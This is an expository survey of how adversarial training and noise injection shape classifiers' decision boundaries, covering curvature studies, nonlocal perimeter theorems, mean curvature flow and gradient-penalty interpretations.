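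The two networks differ much less in random subspaces than in adversarial ones. One would expect this if the boundary bends strongly in only a few directions, because averaging over random directions hides them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe a related effect in pictures of the boundary. The boundary is usually far away in slices through an image along two random directions, but in slices along chosen directions it can be close and either flat or strongly curved. A study that samples only random directions will therefore tend to understate the effect of adversarial training.

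Paiton and colleagues repeated the distance measurements on a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, and found the same pattern. They checked that network's curvature on only 10 images, in eight directions each. They trained one network of each kind on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST they trained five with different random seeds and saw little variation. The networks in the curvature analysis had a smooth activation function, so strictly speaking the curvature results don't cover ReLU networks. The study didn't include any networks trained on random noise.

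One of their measurements doesn't fit with a simpler boundary. They counted which wrong classes the 50 perturbations led to and computed the entropy of the counts, which is higher when the perturbations spread evenly over many classes. For ResNet-50, adversarial training raised this entropy for eight of the ten classes (from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, for example) and lowered it for birds and ships. An image in the robust network thus tends to border more classes. The effect is smaller in the larger network, where entropy rose for six classes. The entropy for cats rose in one network and fell in the other, which is not surprising with only ten images per class.

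### Earlier evidence from the loss

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took a normally trained ResNet-18 and continued training it on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They compared the network before and after this extra training to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. In slices through the input space, the decision boundary looked flatter, more regular and farther from the data points after the extra training.

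However, they measured the curvature of the loss. At each of 100 test images, they estimated the 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) from how much the gradient changed over a short step. A few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero. Adversarial fine-tuning made the large ones much smaller.

A simpler check supports the same conclusion. If the loss is nearly linear around an image, one large FGSM step should lower accuracy almost as much as many small PGD steps. With a budget of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so the gap shrank from about 38 points to 4.

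They then asked whether flatness causes robustness or only accompanies it. Suppose the loss is quadratic near an image. Let c be how much it has to rise before the label changes, ‖g‖ the length of its gradient and ν > 0 the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. Then the margin is at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, this bound is close to 1 when ν is close to zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. So for a given slope, more curvature allows a shorter attack. To test this on real networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained without adversarial examples and penalized changes in the gradient over a short step. At a budget of 8/255, this penalty alone gave ResNet-18 an accuracy of 36.3% under 20-step PGD, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training and 43.7% for adversarial training, though it also lowered clean accuracy. The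 penalty therefore achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training without any adversarial examples. They acknowledge that the remaining gap could come from effects that a quadratic approximation misses or from imperfect settings.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on the attack used. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that networks trained on one-step attacks, on MNIST and ImageNet, developed sharp curvature in their loss very close to the data. One-step attacks then moved inputs in useless directions and failed. Adversarial training can therefore make the loss less smooth if the attack is too weak. Piwek and colleagues also trained with a one-step attack, but their piece counts still fell.

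### Flatter, or only less steep?

A smaller Hessian doesn't prove that a network is more linear, because scaling a function down also shrinks its second derivatives. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection and proposes measuring normalized curvature, which is the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient.

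The objection is strong because adversarial training does shrink gradients a lot. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared publicly available ImageNet networks on 10,000 images by summing the absolute values of the loss gradient over all pixels. The average sum was 3,013 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For Swin-B, a more modern architecture, the averages were 3,892 and 37.

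Shrinking gradients may be enough to get most of the robustness of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin network on unperturbed images only, with a penalty on the size of the gradient. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. The penalty failed on a ReLU version of ResNet-50 but worked once they switched to a smooth activation function. This makes sense, since a gradient at one point predicts the loss nearby only if the function doesn't bend abruptly. Srinivas and colleagues suspect that gradient penalties also reduce the Hessian. If so, experiments of this kind can't fully separate the effect of small gradients from that of low curvature.

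*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al., 2026) tests linearity directly by measuring how large a random perturbation to an image can be before the network's features stop changing in proportion to it. The threshold is a 10% deviation in size or direction. Perturbations are measured in gray levels, where one gray level is an average pixel change of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

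Adversarial training made ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet far less sensitive, but it did not make them linear over a longer distance. With ℓ2 budgets from 0.03 to 5, the threshold stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels, close to its value for ordinary training. Over the same range, the length of the predicted response fell by a factor of about 41 (about 1,700 when squared). Beyond the threshold, the actual response outgrew the prediction by more at larger budgets.

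This result is evidence against the broad claim that adversarial training makes networks more linear everywhere. It is weaker evidence against the claim about the boundary, because the perturbations were random, and Paiton and colleagues also found the smallest contrast in random directions. Their curvature formula divides by the length of the gradient, so a gentle slope alone doesn't produce a low curvature score. The available evidence suggests that adversarial training flattens the boundary in the directions that matter to an attacker and mainly weakens the network's response to random perturbations.

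### Linear regions near the data

Several recent studies count a network's linear regions instead of its boundary pieces. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024), the number of regions around data points rose and fell during long training runs, and robustness to AutoAttack increased late in those runs. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) also links a late drop in the number of regions near the data to higher robustness.

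These results don't establish that robust networks have simpler boundaries. The same work describes networks that become flat near the data while their creases gather around the decision boundary, so the count near the data can fall even if the boundary has more pieces than before. The networks in these runs also became robust late in training, without a change of training method, so the runs are not a comparison of adversarial and plain training.

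Region counts have another weakness. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) found that the density of regions distinguished networks fitted to randomly corrupted labels from networks trained on clean labels less clearly than another measure of nonlinearity did. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) uses a different count that measures the boundary more directly. It counts the connected patches with the same predicted label along random lines or planes through the input space of CIFAR-10 networks. The average ranged from 2 to 20 depending on the architecture and correlated strongly with test accuracy. It would be straightforward to apply this count to networks before and after adversarial training, and unlike exact piece counts, it would scale to image classifiers.

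### Noise injection beyond two dimensions

Researchers have studied noise-trained networks far less. The closest recent measurement is in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), where networks learned exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two conditions holds) from inputs described by angles. With more noise in training, the outputs changed more gradually across the class boundaries, and the curvature near the class centers fell.

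That curvature is a property of the network's internal representation of the inputs, not of its decision boundary. Past a certain noise level, the curvature became negative and kept falling, so lower curvature here does not mean a flatter representation. The task is also a toy problem.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of boundary curvature or boundary pieces for image classifiers trained with noise. The direct evidence that noise injection simplifies boundaries therefore comes only from the spiral experiment. Such a measurement would not be hard to make, since the method of Paiton and colleagues works on any trained network with smooth activations, whatever perturbations it was trained on.

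## Why does adversarial training shorten the boundary?

For a two-class problem, a classifier's error under attack equals its clean error plus ε times a quantity that acts like the length of its decision boundary, where ε is the largest perturbation the attacker can make. Minimizing the error under attack therefore means accepting some mistakes on clean data to get a shorter boundary, and a larger ε gives boundary length more weight. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) proves this for the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

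### Error under attack as clean error plus perimeter

Let A be the region where the classifier answers +1, and Aᶜ everything outside it. For any set S, let P₊(S) be the share of all data that lies in S and belongs to class +1, and let P₋(S) be the share of all data that lies in S and belongs to class −1. The classifier gets the −1 data inside A and the +1 data outside A wrong, so its clean error is E₀(A) = P₋(A) + P₊(Aᶜ).

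An attacker can make the classifier fail on a −1 point whenever that point lies less than ε from A, and on a +1 point whenever it lies less than ε from Aᶜ. A point inside A is at distance zero from A. The −1 points that fail under attack are therefore the ones already inside A plus the ones in a strip of width ε just outside it. The same holds for class +1 with the roles of A and Aᶜ swapped. Adding up all the failures gives the error under attack:

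$$E_\varepsilon(A) = E_0(A) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big[P_-\big(\text{outside }A,\ \text{less than }\varepsilon\text{ from }A\big)+P_+\big(\text{inside }A,\ \text{less than }\varepsilon\text{ from }A^c\big)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the amount of −1 data in the outer strip, which the classifier gets right but the attacker can push into A. The second term is the amount of +1 data in the inner strip, which the attacker can push out of A. A strip of length ℓ and width ε holds about ℓε times the local density of the data, so dividing by ε leaves a length weighted by density. Bungert and colleagues call the result a nonlocal perimeter because it depends on data up to ε away from the boundary.

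The product ε·Per_ε(A) is also the gap between clean and robust accuracy. For the two clouds in the first section, that gap is 97.7% − 84.1% = 13.6 percentage points at ε = 0.5, so the perimeter is 0.136 / 0.5 ≈ 0.27. As ε shrinks to zero, the perimeter falls to 0.11, the density of the data on the line. The perimeter is larger at ε = 0.5 because the strips reach into denser parts of the clouds.

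The identity is exact for every budget, any number of dimensions and any distance measure, and for a finite training set as well as a smooth distribution.

A classifier A with the lowest possible error under attack never has a larger perimeter than a classifier B with the lowest possible clean error. Because A is the best under attack, E₀(A) + ε·Per_ε(A) ≤ E₀(B) + ε·Per_ε(B). Because B has the lowest clean error, E₀(B) ≤ E₀(A), so Per_ε(A) ≤ Per_ε(B). By the first inequality, A's clean error exceeds B's by at most ε times the difference between their perimeters. The argument holds whether A and B are chosen from all possible regions or only from those that a particular network can produce.

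A smaller Per_ε doesn't always mean a shorter boundary, because Per_ε counts only correctly classified data, weighted by density. It can also fall because the boundary moves to a region with less data, or because the classifier misclassifies more of the data near the boundary.

### A disc that shrinks

Suppose the data are spread evenly over a large part of the plane, with one unit of data per unit of area, so the amount of misclassified data equals the area it covers. Class +1 is the disc of radius 1 around the origin, class −1 is everything else, and every label is correct. The attacker can move each point by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.1. We compare classifiers that predict +1 inside a disc of radius s around the origin and −1 outside it, with s between 0.9 and 1.1.

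The attacker can flip every −1 point out to radius s + ε and every +1 point from radius s − ε outwards. The flipped −1 points fill the ring between radius 1 and s + ε, and the flipped +1 points fill the ring between s − ε and 1. Together their area is

$$\pi\big((s+\varepsilon)^2-1\big)+\pi\big(1-(s-\varepsilon)^2\big)=4\pi s\varepsilon$$

which is 2ε times the boundary length 2πs. The shortest boundary in the range therefore wins.

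| Radius s | Boundary length | Clean error | −1 data in outer strip | +1 data in inner strip | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8π | 0.19π | 0 | 0.17π | 0.36π |
| 0.95 | 1.9π | 0.0975π | 0.1025π | 0.18π | 0.38π |
| 1 | 2π | 0 | 0.21π | 0.19π | 0.40π |
| 1.05 | 2.1π | 0.1025π | 0.22π | 0.0975π | 0.42π |
| 1.1 | 2.2π | 0.21π | 0.23π | 0 | 0.44π |

Shrinking the disc below s = 0.9 doesn't help, because at s = 0.9 the attacker already can't move any −1 point into the disc. A smaller disc only misclassifies more of class +1. At s = 0.8 the error under attack is 0.51π.

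The boundary moves inwards because a ring just inside a circle has less area than an equally wide ring just outside it. If the true border is instead a straight line through evenly spread data with correct labels, shifting the boundary by up to ε doesn't change the error under attack. So in this setting, moving the boundary reduces that error only where the border curves. More generally, if every point that the classifier mislabels lies within ε of its boundary, the attacker succeeds on exactly the data within ε of the boundary. With evenly spread data, the boundary with the lowest error under attack is then the one with the smallest area within ε of it.

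The disc also shows how Per_ε can exaggerate the shortening. Between s = 1 and s = 0.9, the nonlocal perimeter falls by more than half, from 4π to 1.7π, while the boundary's length falls by only 10%. Most of the drop comes from the outer strip, where the data now belong to class +1 and count as clean errors.

Noisy labels make the shift smaller. Suppose the probability of class +1 falls steadily from 100% at radius 0.5 to 0% at radius 1.5, so that the Bayes classifier is still the unit disc. The radius that minimizes the error under attack is then 0.94 for a budget of 0.1 and 0.97 for a budget of 0.05. Moving the boundary inwards lowers clean accuracy, slowly at first and then faster, so the best radius is where any further loss would equal the gain from a shorter perimeter.

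### An island that disappears

In the second example, parts of the boundary disappear. The data are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, again with correct labels. Class +1 occupies a small island between 4 and 4.6 and a large stretch between 7 and 10, and class −1 occupies the rest. The budget is 0.2.

The Bayes classifier has boundary points at 4, 4.6 and 7. The attacker can flip the predictions in a stretch of length 0.4 around each point, which contains 4% of the data, so the error under attack is 12%. A classifier that ignores the island between 4 and 4.6 misclassifies all of it, which is 6% of the data. But its only boundary point is at 7, where the attacker can flip another 4%, so its error under attack is 10%.

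| Where the classifier answers +1 | Clean error | Correct but within reach of the attacker | Error under attack | Boundary points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4.6) and (7, 10) | 0% | 12% | 12% | 3 |
| (7, 10) | 6% | 4% | 10% | 1 |
| (4.2, 4.4) and (7, 10) | 4% | 6% | 10% | 3 |

A classifier should drop the island if it is narrower than 4ε. Keeping it exposes 4ε of data to attack around its two boundary points, while dropping it misclassifies its whole width. With a width of 0.6, the island should be dropped when ε exceeds 0.15. The disc in the previous example follows a similar rule. Its best radius is 1 − ε until ε reaches 0.5, when the attacker can flip all of class +1 anyway.

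Minimizing the error under attack allows the simple boundary here but doesn't require it. In the last row of the table, a classifier that keeps only the middle third of the island has the same error under attack as one that drops the island, and a lower clean error. The error under attack would still be 10% if the classifier answered +1 on any subset of the stretch from 4.2 to 4.4, however fragmented. The attacker can flip every point of the island in any case, and the fragments are too far from the class −1 data for the attacker to move any of those points into them.

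Bungert and colleagues show that when no label is noisy, the clean error equals the amount of data on which the classifier's region differs from the true region. The task is then to find a region close to the true one with a small perimeter. This is the same kind of problem as cleaning specks from a black-and-white picture, which researchers in image processing have studied extensively. Noise injection can also remove an island like this one, but it averages instead of using the worst case.

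### Features narrower than twice the budget

Thin spikes and small fragments don't help against an attacker. Suppose we shrink any region A classified as +1 by removing all points within ε of its edge, then expand the result by ε. The new region lies inside A and lacks every part of A too thin to hold a ball of radius ε. No −1 point is closer to the new region than it was to A, so no new −1 point is at risk. A +1 point was safe before only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lay in A, and that ball also lies in the new region. So the error under attack cannot rise. Expanding first and then shrinking fills thin gaps in the region, and it cannot raise the error under attack either.

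Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, uses this argument to prove a result about adversarial Bayes classifiers, which have the lowest possible error under attack. If the data lie on a line and have a density, every such classifier is equivalent to one whose boundary points are all more than 2ε apart. Two of these classifiers are equivalent if every region that contains their overlap and lies within their union is also optimal. The classifiers in the last two rows of the island table are equivalent in this sense.

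The theorem limits how many boundary points an optimal classifier needs. On a line of length 10 with a budget of 0.2, some optimal classifier has at most 25, however often the true label alternates. Frank also proves that the number of intervals in the classifier's regions cannot increase as the budget grows. This result assumes that the data fill a single interval and that labels are noisy practically everywhere, so it doesn't cover the island.

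Frank gives an example similar to the island, with a −1 region of width 1/2 in the middle of class +1, which is three times as dense. The best classifier keeps the region up to a budget of 1/8 and can drop it beyond that. This threshold is again a quarter of the region's width. At a budget of exactly 1/8, an attacker does equally well against two optimal classifiers, but their clean errors are 5% and 10%.

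For the Bayes classifier, the two classes are equally dense at each boundary point. Under attack, at each remaining boundary point, the density of class +1 at a distance ε inside the +1 region must equal the density of class −1 at a distance ε outside it. For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spread, the best boundary stays halfway between the means until ε reaches half the distance between them. Beyond that, giving every input the same label is at least as good.

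The balance can also move the boundary a long way without removing any of it. Suppose both classes are centered at 0 and equally common, with a standard deviation of 1 for class +1 and 2 for class −1. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 between −1.36 and 1.36. With a budget of 0.5, Frank's formula moves the boundary points out to −2.35 and 2.35, which lowers the error under attack from 51.9% to 45.5%. There are still two boundary points, but the density of the data at each drops from 0.158 to 0.063, so the perimeter shrinks only because the boundary has moved to a sparser region.

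The spacing theorem fails in more than one dimension. The equivalent property would be that a ball of radius ε fits against the boundary from both sides at every point, which would rule out sharp spikes and notches. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) points to an example by Bungert and colleagues in which no optimal classifier has this property. Shrinking a region and then expanding it makes it smooth from one side, and expanding then shrinking makes it smooth from the other, but a single region may not be able to have both properties.

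A weaker guarantee still holds for ℓ2 attacks. Bungert and colleagues prove that at least one optimal classifier has a boundary without corners. Over a short distance r, the boundary's direction changes by at most a constant times the cube root of r. This is true for any attack budget above zero and any data distribution, including a finite training set and cases where the Bayes classifier's boundary is jagged. As with the fragments of the island, the guarantee does not cover every optimal classifier.

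### What a very small budget selects

When the attack budget ε is tiny, the perimeter term is tiny too, and the best classifier under attack is nearly a Bayes classifier. If there are several Bayes classifiers, the perimeter term favors those with the smallest perimeter. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, proved that under some conditions on the data, the optimal classifiers under attack converge to a Bayes classifier with the smallest perimeter as ε goes to zero. These conditions allow the densities to have jumps.

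In the limit, the nonlocal perimeter becomes an ordinary one. If the class densities are smooth, it is the length of the boundary weighted by the total data density along it. If both densities jump at the same place, as in the disc example, the limit contains an extra term that depends on which way the boundary faces. The two classes also play different roles, because the outer strip counts only class −1 and the inner strip only class +1. In one of Bungert and Stinson's one-dimensional examples, an imbalance between the classes determines which Bayes classifier has the smallest perimeter.

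For small nonzero budgets ε, mean curvature flow partly describes how the boundary moves as ε grows. In this flow, each point of a surface moves in the direction the surface bends, at a speed equal to the mean curvature there. A circle of radius r shrinks at speed 1/r, so small circles vanish quickly and large ones hardly move. Bumps flatten for the same reason, and straight lines stay where they are.

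Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, derive a version of this flow that takes the density ρ of the data into account. The boundary moves into the +1 region at speed

$$V = H - \nabla \log\rho\cdot\nu$$

where H is the sum of the boundary's principal curvatures and ν is the direction pointing straight into the region. The second term pushes the boundary away from dense data. With evenly spread data it vanishes, and a circle that starts with radius 1 has radius √(1 − 2t) after time t.

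The theorem covers a modified training scheme, not adversarial training itself. The scheme starts from a Bayes classifier and repeatedly updates its region. Each update minimizes the nonlocal perimeter plus a penalty for every point whose label changes, equal to the point's distance from the previous boundary divided by ε. In effect, the trainer prepares for an attacker who has a small budget ε at any moment but can respond to each new classifier, up to a total budget T. As ε goes to zero, the sequence of regions follows the weighted flow until the flow develops a singularity, such as a bubble vanishing or a thin neck pinching off. The theorem assumes smooth densities and a smooth initial boundary that stays away from the edge of the data.

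The boundary would not move for small ε if the penalty were a constant 1/ε instead of depending on distance. Relabeling a thin layer of thickness h would then add a penalty of about h/ε per unit of boundary length and reduce the perimeter by only about H·h, so for small ε the added penalty would always be larger. For the original training problem, Bungert, Laux and Stinson cite earlier work by García Trillos and Murray, who showed that the optimal classifier follows a related geometric flow, but only for sufficiently small budgets and only while the solution stays smooth. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows that the total displacement is at most of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth and of order √ε if it has corners.

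Mean curvature flow might explain why adversarial training flattens the decision boundaries of image classifiers, as Paiton and colleagues found. But the flow reduces length, or area in higher dimensions, and a surface can bend strongly even when it has little area to lose. A soap film stretched between two rings has the least area of any nearby surface, yet it curves one way around its waist and the opposite way from ring to ring. These curvatures cancel, so the mean curvature H is zero and the flow leaves the film still. Paiton and colleagues found curvatures of both signs at every boundary point they examined, so the flow alone does not predict that all the curvatures should shrink.

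### Two-layer neural networks

All the results so far concern regions of any shape, but a network can produce only some of them. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extend the small-budget result to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on a finite sample, in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They wanted to explain why adversarially trained networks have sparse saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output.

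A network computes a score f(x), so they replace the perimeter by its counterpart for functions, the nonlocal total variation. For each −1 training point, it measures how much the score can rise within the budget, and for each +1 point how much it can fall. It then averages these changes and divides by ε. The total variation equals the perimeters of the regions {f > t} added up over all thresholds t, so it penalizes the length of every level set of the score, and the decision boundary is one of them. Their training objective is

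$$\text{loss} + \varepsilon\cdot\text{total variation} + \lambda\cdot\text{weight decay}$$

where weight decay is half the sum of the squared weights and λ sets its strength.

Their theorem lets the number of training points n and the number of neurons grow while ε and λ shrink. One allowed choice is to use n neurons and set both ε and λ to n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for 1,000 training points. Networks that minimize the objective then converge, along a subsequence, to a function with the lowest possible loss on the whole distribution. Among all such functions, the limit has the smallest value of

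$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_{*}\,\rho(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]$$

The integral is the average size of the score's gradient over the data. Size means the gradient's ordinary length for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates for ℓ∞ attacks. The term [f] is the smallest weight-decay cost at which a network of any width can compute f, and α is the limit of λ/ε. Penalizing a sum of absolute values tends to favor vectors with many zeros, so the theorem offers an explanation for sparse saliency maps under ℓ∞ attacks.

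Lunk and colleagues tested the tie-breaking directly in a toy experiment. The data lie in a square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. In the inner square, where both run from −0.5 to 0.5, each label has a probability of 50%, so any boundary there is equally accurate. Outside it, the likelier label has a probability of 90%, and the best possible accuracy overall is 80%. They trained networks with 2,000 neurons on 1,000 points, with a budget of 0.24.

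With ordinary training, the network fitted the random labels, so its boundary oscillated through the inner square. Adversarial training and the total-variation objective both produced much shorter and simpler boundaries. The ordinarily trained network had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy under every attack. In another test, with 100 to 10,000 training points, the penalty in the theorem was orders of magnitude smaller with the total-variation objective than with ordinary training. This is the clearest evidence that an attacker's budget leads real networks to learn short boundaries, although it comes from two-dimensional data that the researchers designed to have a tie.

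The shape of the selected boundary depended on the attack. The labels outside the inner square force the boundary to reach two of the square's opposite corners. With ℓ2 attacks, the trained networks joined these corners with a boundary roughly along the diagonal, which is the shortest path. With ℓ∞ attacks, parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes.

The ℓ∞ result is less favorable to simplicity because a staircase can have the same ℓ∞ perimeter as a straight line. The points within ℓ∞ distance ε of a diagonal line form a band √2 times as wide as the band around a horizontal or vertical line. The diagonal of the inner square has length √2, so its ℓ∞ perimeter per side is √2 × √2 = 2. A staircase between the same corners has length 2 and perimeter 2. This holds for every staircase that only moves right and up, whether it has one step or a hundred. Attacks on images are usually ℓ∞ attacks,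 so something other than perimeter has to favor the straight boundary. In a two-layer network weight decay can, because every crease needs a neuron whose weights add to the penalty. This fits the finding of Piwek and colleagues that, in ordinary training, the number of pieces in the boundary fell late in training only when weight decay was on.

Lunk and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several budgets and five random seeds each, and examined ResNet-50 networks that others had trained on ImageNet. With small budgets, clean accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training, while the gradients became sparser and their ℓ1 norm (the sum of the coordinates' absolute values) fell substantially. Hoyer sparsity, which compares a gradient's ℓ1 norm with its length, rose with the ℓ∞ budget. Neither ℓ2 adversarial training nor weight decay alone increased it, which supports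 the link to the ℓ∞ norm.

These image experiments provide little evidence about the boundary, because the drop in gradient size could reflect either a shorter boundary or just a less steep network. Srinivas and colleagues raised the same ambiguity about curvature.

### From the theorems to deep networks

The perimeter identity is exact for the 0-1 loss, but a network can't be trained directly on that loss because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Adversarial training normally minimizes the cross-entropy loss under attack instead. Without an attacker, driving the cross-entropy loss to its minimum also drives the clean error to its minimum. Frank's paper on consistency shows that the corresponding guarantee can fail under attack. For data with a density, a convex loss such as cross-entropy reliably leads to the lowest error under attack if and only if all adversarial Bayes classifiers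 are equivalent in the sense described above.

That condition can fail for very simple data. In one of Frank's examples, the data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the probability of class +1 is 25% on the left half and 75% on the right. For any budget ε up to 1/3, a classifier can switch its answer at any point within ε of 0 and still have the lowest error under attack. These classifiers are not equivalent, so minimizing the cross-entropy loss under attack is not guaranteed to minimize error under attack, even when ε is tiny. The guarantee does hold for two Gaussian classes with the same spread if ε is less than half the distance between their means.

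The objective that Lunk and colleagues analyze avoids part of this problem because it adds the total variation to whatever loss the trainer uses. With cross-entropy, however, it is no longer the same as adversarial training and is closer to TRADES, a variant that a later section describes. On CIFAR-10 the two objectives gave very similar results, with the total-variation objective slightly ahead in robust accuracy, so the difference may matter little in practice.

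The amount of data is a larger obstacle. Bungert and Stinson's selection result assumes that the learner knows the whole distribution. Morris and colleagues extend their bounds on the boundary's movement to a finite sample, but the number of points required grows like ε^(−Cd), where d is the number of input coordinates and C lies between 3/2 and 3. With ε = 0.1 and C = 2, a two-dimensional problem requires about 10,000 points. For the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, even C = 3/2 gives more than 10^4,600 points, while the training set has 50,000 images. The conditions in Lunk and colleagues' theorem avoid this exponential dependence on dimension because two-layer networks with small weights are much less flexible than arbitrary regions. That advantage does not yet extend to ordinary deep networks, for which Lunk and colleagues say no comparable mathematical framework exists.

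On a finite training set, the perimeter also constrains the boundary only near the data points, because it counts only training points within ε of the boundary. If the two classes in the training set lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier can separate them while keeping its boundary at least ε from every point. Any such classifier has zero error under attack, even if its boundary is as crumpled as the network allows within the remaining gap. In the spiral experiment, the budget was roughly as large as the margin, which left the boundary little room to crumple.

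The theorems also assume that training finds the best classifier or comes very close to it. Lunk and colleagues require the gap between the trained network's objective and the lowest possible value to shrink faster than ε. This requirement is strict because the perimeter term, which favors shorter boundaries, is also of order ε. A network that misses the minimum by more than that could have any of the boundaries the perimeter term is supposed to rule out. Gradient descent on a deep network is not guaranteed to get this close, and the PGD attack used in training only approximates the worst case.

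Adversarial training does, however, clearly reduce the perimeter of deep networks in one sense. Paiton and colleagues found a boundary within 0.1 of 46% of correctly classified images for the ordinary network and 5% for the adversarially trained one. Dividing both by 0.1 gives nonlocal perimeters of 4.6 and 0.5, a ninefold reduction. This does not independently confirm the theory, because a small nonlocal perimeter just means a small gap between clean and robust accuracy. Any training method that makes a network robust will reduce this perimeter, whether the boundary becomes shorter or only moves away from the images.

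## Why does noise injection smooth the boundary?

Noise injection trains a classifier to give an example and its noisy copies the same label. Where copies from different classes overlap, no classifier can label every copy correctly, and the best one gives each point the label most common among the noisy copies near it. This averaging flattens bends in the boundary, rounds its corners and removes small isolated regions. Weak noise has an effect similar to penalizing steep changes in the classifier's score.

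### A penalty on steep scores

Take a single score f, labels y of +1 and −1, and the squared loss (f(x) − y)². For small noise δ, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The noise averages to zero, its coordinates are independent, and each has variance σ². Substituting the expansion into the loss and averaging over the noise therefore leaves

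$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[(f(x+\delta)-y)^2\big]\approx (f-y)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2+\sigma^2 (f-y)\,\Delta f$$

The Laplacian Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f in each coordinate. The middle term penalizes steepness. The last term can be negative without limit, so it doesn't work as a penalty on its own.

Bishop (1995) argued in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that the Laplacian term is negligible when the noise is weak. Without noise, the best score at x is the average label there, and weak noise changes it only by an amount of order σ². At the best score, the gap f − y averaged over the labels at x is therefore of order σ², which makes the Laplacian term of order σ⁴. Individual labels can still be noisy, because only the average gap needs to be small. This leaves the ordinary loss plus σ²‖∇f‖². Bishop defines the loss with a factor of ½, so his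 penalty is ½σ²‖∇f‖².

Bishop concluded that the same function minimizes the loss with and without the Laplacian term. This conclusion is too strong, because a term can be zero at a minimum and still shift the minimum. If the data are spread evenly along a line and the target is the wave sin(kx), with σk = 0.2, the best score under noise is the same wave with its height reduced from 1 to 0.980. The gradient penalty alone reduces the height to 0.962, which is about twice as large a reduction. The gradient penalty alone therefore gives the right direction of the effect but can overstate its size.

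The penalty also makes the loss grow with the length of the boundary. Suppose the data are spread evenly over the plane, with one unit of data per unit of area, and a sharp border separates the classes. The score has to rise from −1 to +1 across the border. A steep rise increases the penalty, and a gradual one fits the labels near the border badly. The best compromise adds 2σ to the loss per unit of border length. Bishop's argument does not strictly hold at a sharp border, where the best score differs a lot from the labels, but an exact calculation with noise gives a similar value of 2.26σ. Under attack, the corresponding increase was 2ε, measured in errors instead of squared loss. In both cases, the loss favors a short boundary when the learner can choose between boundaries.

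For the cross-entropy loss, let a be the score and p the probability of class +1 that the network computes from it. Bishop's penalty then becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla a\|^2$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the boundary, where p = 0.5, and only 0.01 where p = 0.99. The penalty therefore acts mostly on examples near the boundary, and a network can reduce it by becoming more confident. For example, if a point is at distance 1 from a flat boundary and the score rises by 2 per unit of distance, p(1 − p)‖∇a‖² is 0.42. Multiplying the score by five lowers this to 0.0045 without moving the boundary.

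The network can't escape the effect of real noise this way. Noise with σ = 0.4 carries this point across the boundary 0.6% of the time, and the loss from each crossing increases as the score grows. The small-noise formula leaves out these rare crossings, but they push a confident network's boundary away from the data.

### Noise in hidden layers

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the calculation to noise in every layer except the output. For the squared loss with Bishop's factor of ½, the main term is

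$$\frac12\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2\,\|J_k\|^2$$

where J_k contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activations of layer k, the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and layer 0 is the input. For cross-entropy, their penalty again weights each output's squared gradient by p(1 − p).

This sum smooths the last layers most. In a three-layer network, noise added to the input passes through all three layers, noise added after the first layer passes through the second and third, and noise added after the second passes only through the third. The third layer's derivative therefore appears in all three penalties, and the first layer's in only one. Camuto and colleagues found that, as predicted, a measure of each layer's steepness fell towards the output in six-layer ReLU networks trained with noise. Networks trained without noise did not show this pattern.

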